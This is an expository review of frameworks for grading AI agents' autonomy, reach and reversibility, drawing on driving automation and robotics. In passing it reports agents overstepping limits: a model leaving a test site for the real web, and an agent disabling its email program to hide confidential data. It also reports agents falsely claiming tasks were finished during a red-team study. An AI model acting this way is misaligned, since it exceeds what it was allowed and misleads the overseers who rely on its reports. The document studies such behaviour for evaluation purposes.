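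*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) adapts empowerment to agents that work with text. It estimates the influence of the actions an agent actually tends to take, rather than the maximum influence its actions could have, so this "effective empowerment" describes behaviour more than ability. The method learns from trajectories how much knowing the agent's action, in addition to its present observation, improves the prediction of a later observation. In two small text puzzles where the true values could be calculated directly, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values.

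Agents then worked on the administration pages of a mock online shop, where they first had to find a username and password on a hidden page. OpenAI's GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The negative value results from the approximation. This suggests that the method could flag an agent gaining more access than its developers intended, without anyone having to list dangerous actions in advance.

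The same experiments also produced misleadingly high scores. One of Alibaba's Qwen models often left the test site for the real web, which raised its estimated empowerment even though it failed its tasks. In a customer-service test, small models made up invalid tool calls, and the variety of error messages they got back looked like evidence of control. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not capture influence through other agents' beliefs and decisions. This is a large gap for grading efficacy, because a chatbot in a mediated environment has only that kind of influence.

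### Levels of operational reach

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), a paper on agents for public authorities and other regulated settings, offers a more practical scale. It sorts agents by what they can perceive and affect.

| Level | What the agent can reach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Only the material it receives | Summarises a document |
| L2 | Safe local tools | Flags missing fields in a draft form |
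| L3 | Outside sources, read-only | Searches a case-law database and writes a memo |
| L4 | Outside records, with changes that are cheap to undo | Adds a pending note that a caseworker can amend |
| L5 | Outside records, with changes that are costly to undo | Submits a filing that takes a formal cancellation or appeal to reverse |

An agent at one level can typically also do everything at the levels below it. Safin and Balta call this scale "agency" and use the same labels, L1 to L5, for a separate scale of autonomy, so "an L4 agent" is ambiguous unless the writer names the scale.

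The trading agent is at L5 on this scale, since Safin and Balta include payments among their examples of that level. The level doesn't depend on whether the agent acts on software, objects or people. Unlike empowerment over observations, the scale separates an agent that can only look things up from one that can change them. But it reflects stakes no better than empowerment does, since a nonrefundable payment of five dollars and a payment of five million are both at L5.

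Safin and Balta argue that an action's reversibility does not depend on who authorises it. Requiring a person to approve a filing changes the agent's autonomy and can make a mistaken filing less likely, but it does not make the filing easier to withdraw. That depends on the system that receives the filing and on the practical burden of withdrawing it. If reversibility depended on approval, a company could lower an agent's grade for reach just by adding a confirmation button.

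Changing the action itself does lower the grade. In what Safin and Balta call write staging, the agent saves a draft or pending record, and a separate step makes it official. The agent's own write is then at L4, since anyone can easily discard the draft. The final step is still just as hard to reverse, so an agent that can also carry out that step remains at L5.

### Grading by reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, build a whole scale on reversibility.

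| Class | What recovery takes |
|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action has no outside effect |
| R1 | Restoring the earlier state exactly |
| R2 | A further action, at a limited and knowable cost, that leads to an acceptable equivalent |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort |
| R4 | No recovery or compensation is possible |

An action is R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to restore that state without anyone's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The second condition qualifies Safin and Balta's argument. Reversibility depends on who can undo an action, though not on who approved it. If an agent deletes a file that only an administrator can restore, the action is R3 because the agent cannot recover the file by itself, even though the company can.

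The two schemes also treat email differently. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, an agent sorts incoming documents for a public authority and emails each to the responsible department. They place these emails at L4, partly because the recipients can catch errors. That is defensible for internal mail, since a clerk can forward a misdirected document, but forwarding it doesn't undo the disclosure if the clerk has already read somebody's medical details. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which grades tool calls on a different scale from R0 to R3, puts an unsent draft in R1 and an email to an outside recipient in R2. That scale combines reversibility with the breadth of an action's effects, so its R2 does not mean the same as Waghmare and Sufi's.

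In both schemes, the grade can depend on the details of a call as well as on the tool. The same function may delete either a filtered set of records or all of them, so it is unsafe to grade an agent by the names of its tools.

Undoing an action can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi had a program acting as the agent edit a file, let a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the saved original. This erased both edits in all four versions of the test. A method that compared the versions and removed only the agent's change preserved the second writer's work. When both edits were on the same line, it changed nothing and left the conflict unresolved. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database was then exactly as it had been before the agent acted, so a test that checked only for restoration would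 have counted this as a success.

Assigning the classes consistently is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with the help of AI, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. The review was not independent, so it is weak evidence of how often two separate evaluators would agree, but the labels are not yet settled enough for a regulator to rely on.

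Reversibility also needs to be graded alongside severity. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing whether agents recognise risk, rates the intensity, scale and reversibility of a harm separately. Leaking the same password to one person or to a thousand has the same intensity but a different scale. The framework also distinguishes whether someone can restore the data from whether anyone can take back the consequences. In the example of the power grid switch, an operator can turn the electricity back on in a second, but that does not help a patient whose ventilator stopped in the meantime.

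## Scales of autonomy from automation, driving and robotics

Long before anyone built agents from language models, engineers were grading how much of the work a person still does, which is separate from how much an agent can change. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to factory automation in the 1950s and undersea robots in the late 1970s. Carmakers, shipping regulators and makers of surgical robots have since adopted their own scales. Newer scales for AI agents borrow heavily from these, especially from the six levels for self-driving cars, and inherit some of their problems.

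### Ten levels for undersea robots

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and mechanical arms. Divers could not safely go as deep as the work required, and the computers of the time could not do the work alone, so people and computers had to share it. The report described ten ways for a person and a computer to share a decision. Later researchers mostly use a slightly revised wording, summarized below.

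| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
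| 9 | Acts, and determines by itself whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without involving the person |

The steps on the scale measure different things. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows the choice, levels 5 and 6 in how the person consents, and levels 7 to 9 only in what the person learns afterwards. A computer at level 9 is no freer to act than one at level 7, although people may take longer to notice its mistakes. The levels are ranked, but the difference between one level and the next has no fixed meaning.

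A machine can also be at several levels at once. An operator of an experimental arm at MIT in the same period could record a routine for taking a nut off a bolt, then run it by pressing a button. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If it met more than a set amount of resistance, the nut was still attached, and the arm turned it again. Once the nut came free, the arm put it in a box and returned control to the operator, who could also take over at any moment by pulling the control stick. The operator chose the nut without help, which is level 1, while the repeated decision to keep turning was near the top of the scale.

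### Grading four functions separately

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each function can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

An airliner's collision-avoidance system, for example, queries nearby aircraft by radio, works out how soon they will come dangerously close, and tells the pilot to climb or descend. In most aircraft the pilot then flies the manoeuvre by hand, whereas the undersea arm divides the work between person and machine in almost the opposite way.

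| Function | Collision-avoidance system | Undersea arm running its routine |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: it finds other aircraft without the pilot's help | Low: the operator watches the scene, and the arm senses little beyond force |
| Analysing information | High: it predicts when the aircraft will be closest | Low: it compares one force with a set limit |
| Deciding | Middle: it proposes one manoeuvre | Mostly low: the operator picks the nut and starts the routine |
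| Acting | Low: the pilot flies the manoeuvre | High: the arm does all the turning and pulling |

On the ten-level scale, the collision-avoidance system is at level 4, the same level as a travel website that recommends a single flight. That rating does not reflect the two functions in which the system does almost all of the work. In some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can also fly the manoeuvre, which changes the last two rows but not the first two.

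Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers decide what to automate, and how far. They argued that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, so designers should first consider its effects on the people who remain. For example, a pilot who never flies avoidance manoeuvres may be slow to fly one when the autopilot fails. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. By this reasoning, a designer might automate information gathering almost completely but keep a person in charge of risky decisions. An AI agent that may read any file but needs approval to send an email follows the same pattern.

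### The six levels of driving automation

The best-known scale is J3016, which the engineering association SAE International first published in 2014. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, defines its levels by who performs the driving task, who takes over when something goes wrong, and the conditions the system is designed for.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over | Conditions |
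|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable |
| 1 | Person and system, one task each | Person | Person | Limited |
| 2 | System | Person | Person | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, on request | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Any that a human driver could manage |

At Level 2, the driver must watch the road constantly, even if the car does all the steering and braking. At Level 3, the person may stop watching but must be ready to drive when the system signals. At Level 4, the system must bring the car to a safe stop by itself if nobody responds. A main aim of the latest revision was to clear up confusion about the line between Levels 3 and 4, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021).

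An SAE level applies to a driving feature rather than to the whole car, so the same car might park itself at Level 4 and drive on the motorway at Level 2. The level describes the role that the design assigns to the person, whatever the person actually does. A Level 2 feature stays at Level 2 even if the driver falls asleep while using it. The level is therefore based on the feature's design rather than on test results or how people use the car.

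The last column of the table lists the conditions in which the system can drive, the detail people most often omit. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. They can include types of road, speeds, weather, times of day and the boundaries of a mapped area. A shuttle that follows a fenced track at 15 kilometres an hour in dry weather can be at Level 4, and so can a taxi that crosses a large city at night in the rain. Waymo's robotaxis are also at Level 4, as Božović (2026) notes in *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation...*, and reaching Level 5 is very hard because it requires removing the limits on the conditions.

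A maker can even raise a feature's level by narrowing its conditions, without making the car drive any better. Suppose a motorway feature handles everything, including its own faults, except heavy rain, when it prompts the person to take over. The feature is at Level 3 if the maker includes heavy rain in the conditions it is designed for. It reaches Level 4 if the maker instead excludes heavy rain and programs the car to pull over safely when heavy rain begins.

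A higher level doesn't necessarily mean less work for the person either. For example, two people might each spend 100 hours a year in their cars, one with a Level 4 feature that can be used for 5 of those hours and the other with a Level 3 feature that can be used for 60. The first person drives for 95 hours. The second drives for about 40 and can read for most of the rest, but must stay ready to take over.

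Even a Level 4 car with nobody inside may rely on people. The 2021 revision of SAE's standard added terms that separate remote driving from remote assistance. A remote assistant may advise a car on how to get past a parked lorry while the car keeps driving itself. The car stays at Level 4 however often this happens, so SAE's levels do not measure autonomy in the sense of independence from people.

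### Scoring the mission and its surroundings

The Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems framework, produced for the US standards institute NIST in 2005, is an attempt to include the difficulty of the work in the grade. Porter and colleagues describe its three dimensions as the complexity of the mission, the complexity of the environment, and independence from a human operator. The framework grades how hard the operating conditions are, whereas J3016 only requires a maker to state them.

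Two invented robots, each with scores out of ten, show why the three dimensions have to stay apart.

| | Mission | Environment | Independence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot moving boxes along empty aisles | 2 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Bomb-disposal robot under close supervision | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

Both robots have the same average, although one does an easy job alone and the other does a harder job with constant help. An evaluator who published only the average would omit the information the framework is designed to record.

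The independence score also depends on the other two. If someone sent the warehouse robot into a collapsed building, it would soon get stuck, and a person would have to steer it. Its score of nine applies only to an easy mission in an easy place, just as a Level 4 grade applies only under the conditions specified with it.

### INSYTE's eight axes

INSYTE, a framework by Porter and colleagues, grades a system from 0 to 5 on eight axes, arranged in four pairs. It draws on 25 projects in fields such as health care, shipping, mining and farming, and on recent literature about AI agents.

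| Category | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Underspecification: how far the system works without explicit instructions | Adaptiveness: how well it copes with uncertainty and change |
| Functions | Breadth: how many types of task it performs | Depth: how complex those tasks are |
| Environment | Diversity: how rich and open its surroundings are | Dynamism: how often and how fast they change |
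| Independence | From intervention: whether people must step in | From oversight: whether people must watch constantly |

With six grades on each of eight axes, there are $6^8 = 1{,}679{,}616$ possible profiles. Porter and colleagues draw each profile as a radar chart, in which the axes spread out like spokes and a line connects the system's grades. They do not add up the grades or rank the axes.

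The robot vacuum cleaner that Bent rated has very uneven grades. If it follows fixed rules, it gets 0 for underspecification. It has built-in responses to several known kinds of change, such as a chair in its way or a low battery, which fits grade 2 for adaptiveness. Its breadth is minimal. It would score high on both kinds of independence, because nobody needs to step in or watch while it cleans. A language-model agent that asks its user to approve every action would get high grades for design and breadth but low ones for independence.

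Independence from human intervention is different from independence from human oversight. A control system in a power station may run for weeks without anyone changing a setting, while safety rules require an operator to watch it day and night. A Level 3 car needs no constant watching but may need a person to take over at short notice. Porter and colleagues criticise Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four-part profile of AI agents for combining intervention and oversight in a single dimension. The criticism is fair because watching a system and intervening in it place different demands on a person.

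INSYTE also has gaps. A system gets grade 1 for underspecification if its makers wrote most of its requirements as rules, typically over two thirds, and it learned the rest. It gets grade 2 if the rules cover a smaller part, typically under one third. A system with half of each fits neither description well, and it is unclear how to count requirements. Language models are also hard to grade. They first learn from unlabelled text, which suggests grade 4, but developers often then train them with frequent human feedback, which is part of the description of grade 3.

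The chart can also mislead. Porter and colleagues intend it as an immediate visual summary of a system's overall capability, and a reader in a hurry will probably look at the size of the shape. With eight axes and grades $x_1, \ldots, x_8$, its area is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sin 45^\circ\,(x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + \cdots + x_7x_8 + x_8x_1).$$

A system graded 5 on the first four axes and 1 on the others has an area of about 31. A system whose grades alternate between 5 and 1 has an area of about 14, although both sets of grades add up to 24. The area depends on which high grades are next to each other, so readers should compare the axes one at a time.

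### The dispute over levels

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department abandon levels of autonomy altogether. It had reviewed many department-funded studies of such levels and found them of little help in design.

The board's main objection was that a mission consists of many functions, several of which run at once, and the division of work between person and computer can differ for each function and change from minute to minute. A drone may hold its course by itself while an operator aims its camera and a commander picks the next target with some help from software. The drone is then at several levels at once, and the mix may be different an hour later, during landing. The board thought that the services had misread Sheridan's levels as a sequence of goals for engineers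 to reach, when they were a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

The board says this drew attention to the machine and away from the people working with it. Developers built functions to reach a certain level, the designs proved brittle, and the forces had to find extra staff to fill the gaps. This explanation is plausible but hard to verify, because the board also says that unmanned systems were rushed into use during the wars of the time without enough testing or training, which could have had the same result.

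The board wanted designers to replace levels with explicit decisions about who does what in each phase of a mission, covering everyone from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander. It also wanted them to state the trade-offs of each choice. For example, software that follows a plan very efficiently may be slow to detect that the plan no longer makes sense.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, took up the board's findings and added that "autonomy" has two everyday meanings, self-sufficiency (the ability to manage alone) and self-directedness (freedom from outside control). NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. A large team of engineers directed them closely because failure would have been so expensive. A single scale can't represent such a rover well, because it was fairly self-sufficient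 but had little freedom. The distinction resembles the one between what an agent can do and what its operator permits.

A higher level of autonomy is not necessarily better, although ladders suggest it is. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that a machine that works well alone but cannot coordinate with anyone would be difficult to work with. In driving, a Level 3 feature is not necessarily safer than a Level 2 feature, since its user may have been reading for half an hour when the request to take over arrives. Low autonomy does not guarantee low risk either. Porter and colleagues point out that a system at a low level may still be hard for its operator to keep safe, for instance because its surroundings change quickly.

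Levels also have defenders among researchers. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that the engineer David Kaber, whose criticisms opened a journal's special issue on the subject, objected among other things that designers should not use some of the levels at all. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replied that the model he helped devise could meet some of Kaber's concerns if parts of it were simplified and others made more elaborate. He defends it as a way of thinking about trade-offs. More automation usually helps while everything works, but it tends to leave people less able to cope when it fails. To study that pattern, researchers need some way to compare how automated designs are.

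The more practical defence of simple levels is that they give people a shared language for rules. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report marking the scale's tenth anniversary, credits it with establishing common terms for a new field. The US Department of Transportation used the six levels in its policy on automated vehicles. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, this made J3016 the de facto global standard. Some US states have put the levels into law. Despite their objections, Porter and colleagues agree that levels have helped people from different professions compare systems and plan ahead.

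Numbered levels of autonomy are less precise than they look. When the UK Parliament debated a law on automated vehicles, the responsible minister said that the SAE levels "lack the precision needed for technical standards". Carmakers have invented labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" to avoid uncertainty about what counts as Level 3. The same number can also mean different things in different industries. Porter and colleagues found that a Level 3 car relies on a person to take over, whereas a Level 3 ship on one maritime scale does not.

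Most of this dispute arises because levels are used for both design and regulation. The Defense Science Board was concerned with design, and its case is strong there because an engineer has to make a separate decision about each function, which a single number can't determine. A legislature may only need to know whether a driver is allowed to look away from the road. It can use the line between Levels 2 and 3 for that directly, but would have to choose an axis and a threshold before it could use an eight-axis profile. However, a regulator can derive whichever level a rule requires from the full profile, while nobody can reconstruct the profile from the level. It makes sense to record the functions, conditions and human roles first, and to derive a level only where a rule needs one.

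## Scales of autonomy for language-model agents

Scales for agents built on language models usually follow the form of the driving levels, with five or six numbered steps up to full autonomy, but they measure different things. Some grade the user's role, while others grade how many tasks the agent does by itself or whether it can tell when it needs help. The same agent can therefore be near the top of one scale and in the lower half of another.

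### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define each level by the user's role: operator (L1), collaborator (L2), consultant (L3), approver (L4) or observer (L5). They illustrate the levels with the research agent introduced earlier, whose user wants to understand the economic effects of generative AI. The model, tools, computer and request are the same at every level, so only the division of work changes.

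A user acting as an operator does all the long-term planning. The agent helps in each program the user works in, suggesting search queries in the browser, summarising a report at the click of a button, and completing lines of code when the user starts to analyse a dataset. It acts only when the user calls on it or approves its suggestion, and it leaves subjective judgements to the user, such as which source of data is more reliable.

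When the user acts as a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. The user might hand over the reading and summarising but keep the hypotheses and data analysis. The two then work in parallel and put their findings in a shared document. When the agent meets a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. The user can rewrite anything the agent has done and can take over at any time, for instance if the agent repeats the same search endlessly or makes up references.

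A user acting as a consultant may no longer be able to take over the work. The agent does most of the planning and execution, and the user influences it through messages. For example, a user who thinks the statistics should wait until the research questions are settled has to tell the agent, which then rewrites the plan. The agent asks the user which parts of the literature deserve a closer look and whether its references are reliable. The user can also pause the agent and have it redo earlier steps.

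An approver can decide in advance which actions need permission, such as logging in to a website. The agent displays its plan but does not invite comments. It chooses its own sources and datasets, and turns to the user only when it needs a password, cannot get past an obstacle or is about to do something consequential. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an L3 agent might ask the user what the final report should be like, whereas an L4 agent has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks only for confirmation.

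An observer can read the agent's activity log and press an emergency off switch, but has no other control. If the agent gets stuck, it tries other approaches until one works, and it delivers the finished report without having asked anything.

Feng and colleagues recommend L1 for high-stakes expert work and for people practising a skill. They do not treat L5 as the goal. At that level, small errors can build up over many steps with nobody to correct them, so the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments and for work so complex that a user's corrections would make it worse. In June 2025, they placed Microsoft Copilot at L1, OpenAI's Operator at L2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at L3 and the coding agent Devin at L4. Their examples of L5 were research systems, including Voyager, which plays Minecraft.

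The five roles combine how often the agent consults its user with how much the user can intervene. Both decline together in the example, but one can decline without the other. A coding agent may work for an hour without asking its user anything, like an L4 agent, while the user can still interrupt it and edit any file, as at L2. A developer could also move an agent from L2 to L3 just by removing the button that lets the user take over, even though this would not make the agent any better at working alone.

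*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) applied the scale to 30 commercial products, using public information rather than tests. Many span several levels. ChatGPT Agent ranges from L2 to L4. Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, is at L4 to L5 because users have little chance to steer it once it has started. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, is at L1 to L3 while someone designs an agent, but the finished agent runs at L5 if it starts automatically in response to events such as a database change. The level therefore depends on how a product is used, much as an SAE level applies to a driving feature rather than a car.

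### Tasks without oversight

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent's autonomy from A.0 to A.5, on a scale adapted from the levels of driving automation. They grade its efficacy, or how much it can change, separately. At A.0, a system can do only what its principal (whoever directs it) dictates. At A.1, it automates a single task. At A.2, it automates a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control. At A.3, it performs most tasks independently but needs input for critical decisions. At A.4, it can perform all tasks in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in others. At A.5, it performs all tasks without oversight.

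The wording borrowed from driving automation is hard to apply to general-purpose agents. Driving has a short list of tasks, so a car can be graded by how many of them its system performs. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose agent, so the grade depends on which tasks the evaluator counts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo at A.3 because people start and end its games and deal with technical problems. If they had counted only the moves within a game, AlphaGo would perform all the tasks in certain circumstances, which would make it A.4. They grade a Waymo car A.4, even though it may request remote help in unusual situations.

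Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2 because a person has to start each task and check the answers. They place Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3 because it can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. AlphaGo is also at A.3, though it needs no help during a game and can do nothing else. The shared grade is consistent with their framework, which treats the breadth of what a system can do as part of generality, another of its four dimensions. But because such different systems share a grade, a reader cannot tell from "A.3" what the person in charge has to do.

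Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider A.5 undesirable for most systems because the principal loses control. They would accept it only if the system's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are robustly aligned and significantly limited.

### The role of the AI

An older scale comes from *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper on how to grade progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The paper's main scale grades performance. A "competent" system matches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th. A second scale, for autonomy, describes the AI's role.

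At Level 0, people work without AI. At Level 1, the AI is a tool for mundane subtasks, like a grammar checker. At Level 2, it is a consultant that takes a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it, as when someone asks a language model to summarise documents. At Level 3, the person and the AI collaborate as equals. Morris and colleagues give the example of a chess player training with a chess program. At Level 4, the AI is an expert that drives the interaction, while a person gives guidance or does some subtasks. At Level 5, the AI is a fully autonomous agent.

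Morris and colleagues also predicted how capable a system would have to be to "unlock" each level. They thought "emerging" AGI, the category in which they put ChatGPT in 2023, would likely unlock Level 2, and "expert" AGI would likely unlock Level 4. Their example of Level 5 was autonomous personal assistants, which they listed as not yet unlocked and expected to require "exceptional" AGI or better.

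Companies have since released agents that work with almost no user involvement, including Comet. This is not enough to place them at Level 5 on Morris and colleagues' scale, because that definition implies that the agent acts in an aligned way without continuous oversight and knows when to consult people. Feng and colleagues' L5 agent has no way to consult anyone, so an ideal Level 5 assistant in Morris and colleagues' sense would be at L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale if it asked its user one necessary question during a task.

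### Knowing when to hand over

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) extends the levels of driving automation to agents in general. Mirsky studies when an artificial teammate should override an instruction, as a guide dog does when it refuses to walk its handler into traffic. The central step on her scale is the ability to know when to consult people.

Mirsky's example of L0 is a factory arm that repeats fixed motions even if the part is missing. Her L1 example is a grammar checker that suggests corrections, and her L2 example is a robot vacuum cleaner that cleans by itself but needs help with new obstacles. At L3, the agent also decides when to return control to a person, as when a surgical robot stitches a wound unaided but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. An L4 agent works continuously by itself, but people can override it. An L5 agent works by itself in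 all conditions.

The vacuum cleaner stops for a person because it cannot continue, while the surgical robot has to recognise that it should stop for one even though it could go on stitching.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) used this distinction to grade six agents that ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal AI assistant. Each agent had its own virtual machine, long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord. The agents also managed email accounts, and they could run any command on their machines and change any file in their workspaces, including their own instructions. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers gave them tasks and tried to make them fail.

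Shapira and colleagues put the agents at Mirsky's L2. The agents sent emails, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owners. One agent, which was supposed to keep some information confidential but had no tool for deleting emails, disabled its email program without properly checking that the information was gone. In several other cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed they had not, and an agent that wrongly believes a task is finished has no reason to hand it over.

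The agents did, however, often ask their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously, and they passed on some suspicious emails. Frequent questions are thus poor evidence for L3, since an agent can ask about trivial matters and stay silent about serious ones. Mirsky co-wrote the paper, so the grade presumably reflects what she means by the level, but it is a judgement based on case studies. Shapira and colleagues did not measure how often the agents handed over control when they should have, and they write only that the agents "appear to operate" at L2.

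### The Human Agency Scale

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) grades tasks by how much human involvement they need. At H1 on its Human Agency Scale, the agent handles the task entirely by itself. At H2, it needs a little human input to perform at its best. At H3, the person and the agent work as equal partners and do better together than either would alone. At H4, the agent needs human input to succeed at all, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. A higher number means less autonomy for the agent, unlike on the other scales.

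Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on computers. The workers rated how much collaboration between themselves and an AI system each task would need "to complete this task effectively". H3 was the most common rating in 45.2% of the occupations. Shao and colleagues call these ratings the levels that workers desire, but a worker could think a task needs little collaboration and still dislike working that way.

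In parallel, 52 AI experts used the scale to rate what was feasible with the technology of early 2025. Their agreement was 0.511, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is moderate at best, perhaps partly because the definitions are demanding. Establishing that a task is at H3, for example, would require comparing the person alone, the agent alone and the two together.

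### One agent on five scales

The OpenClaw agents' email work shows how much the scales differ. The agents replied to routine messages by themselves and referred unusual or suspicious ones to their owners. Shapira and colleagues graded the agents in general on Mirsky's scale. The other grades follow from the scales' definitions.

| Scale | Basis of the grade | Least autonomous | Most autonomous | OpenClaw agent handling email |
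|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | What the user does | L1, operator | L5, observer | L4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How many tasks run without oversight | A.0 | A.5 | A.3 |
| Morris and colleagues | The role of the AI | 0, no AI | 5, agent | 2 or 4 |
| Mirsky | Independence, including when to hand over | L0 | L5 | L2 |
| Human Agency Scale | How much human involvement the task needs | H5 | H1 | H2 |

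An agent's grade on Morris and colleagues' scale depends on what starts its work. If the owner has to send the message "check email", the agent is a consultant, which acts only when asked. If a scheduled check starts the work, the agent drives the interaction and the owner only helps with difficult cases, which is Level 4. OpenClaw supports both manual prompts and scheduled checks, but its scheduling was faulty for part of the study, so owners often had to prompt the agents by hand.

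The Human Agency Scale rates the task more than the agent. These agents were at H4 for setting up the email accounts, which took a lot of human help, but at H2 for routine correspondence.

The widest gap is between L4 for Feng and colleagues and L2 for Mirsky. At L4, the agent contacts its owner about the cases that need attention, which works only if it can identify those cases. Mirsky's grade reflects doubt that it can. Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an L4 agent can reliably know when to seek approval. The lower grade is the more useful warning for someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone with their inbox.

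An agent's level also depends on its settings. According to *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, OpenClaw's designers intended it to ask for approval before every action, but many users choose "allow always". The scheme labels the intended setting L2 and "allow always" L4. Feng and colleagues' scale also puts "allow always" at L4, but it puts an agent that needs approval for every action at L1.

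Similar labels often mean different things on different scales. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test that runs the same tasks with different amounts of human participation, uses the Human Agency Scale but renames its levels A1 to A5. Its A1 is full automation, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.1 is a system that can automate a single task under close oversight. On the scale in *Data Agents* (2026), which covers agents that work with databases, a system reaches L2 when it can perceive and interact with its environment. An agent with that ability could be at any of Feng and colleagues' five levels.

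Role names are also easy to confuse. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" and "collaborator" for the AI, while Feng and colleagues use them for the user. The OECD's scale, as Lassiter and Bent report it, is coarser than Feng and colleagues' but harder to misread, because it uses neither numbers nor roles. Its four steps distinguish a system that only recommends, one that acts if a person approves, one that acts unless a person stops it, and one that acts without human involvement.

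Converting grades from one scale to another is also risky. Staufer and colleagues required every product in their index to have at least "intermediate" autonomy (A.3), which they equated with Feng and colleagues' L2. L3 would be a closer match, because an A.3 system performs most tasks independently, while an L2 agent shares the planning and the work with its user. Feng worked on both papers, so knowing a scale well does not guarantee an accurate conversion.

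### Design choice or consequence of capability

Feng and colleagues also disagree with Morris and colleagues about what determines an agent's autonomy. Feng and colleagues see it as a design decision, and their research example supports this view because one agent passes through all five levels with the same model and tools. Morris and colleagues hold that autonomy levels correlate with capability, because better systems make new ways of working possible.

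The two positions are closer than they sound. Morris and colleagues write that capability unlocks levels of autonomy but does not determine them. They point out that even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, learners will need ordinary cars for lessons and some people will drive for pleasure. Feng and colleagues grant capability some influence, but they criticise both Morris and colleagues' paper and *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) for suggesting that powerful capabilities serve mainly the higher levels. The latter paper ranks agents by how little user input and developer code they need, and warns that people cede more control at each step. The criticism is somewhat unfair to Morris and colleagues, who recommend low autonomy for some tasks even after AGI.

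A simple inequality can express what they share. Let $a$ be the level of autonomy that a developer chooses, $c$ the agent's capability and $t$ the task. Then a sensible choice satisfies

$$a \le A_{\max}(c, t),$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the highest level at which the agent still does the task well enough. Feng and colleagues are mostly concerned with choosing $a$, and Morris and colleagues with how $A_{\max}$ rises as $c$ grows.

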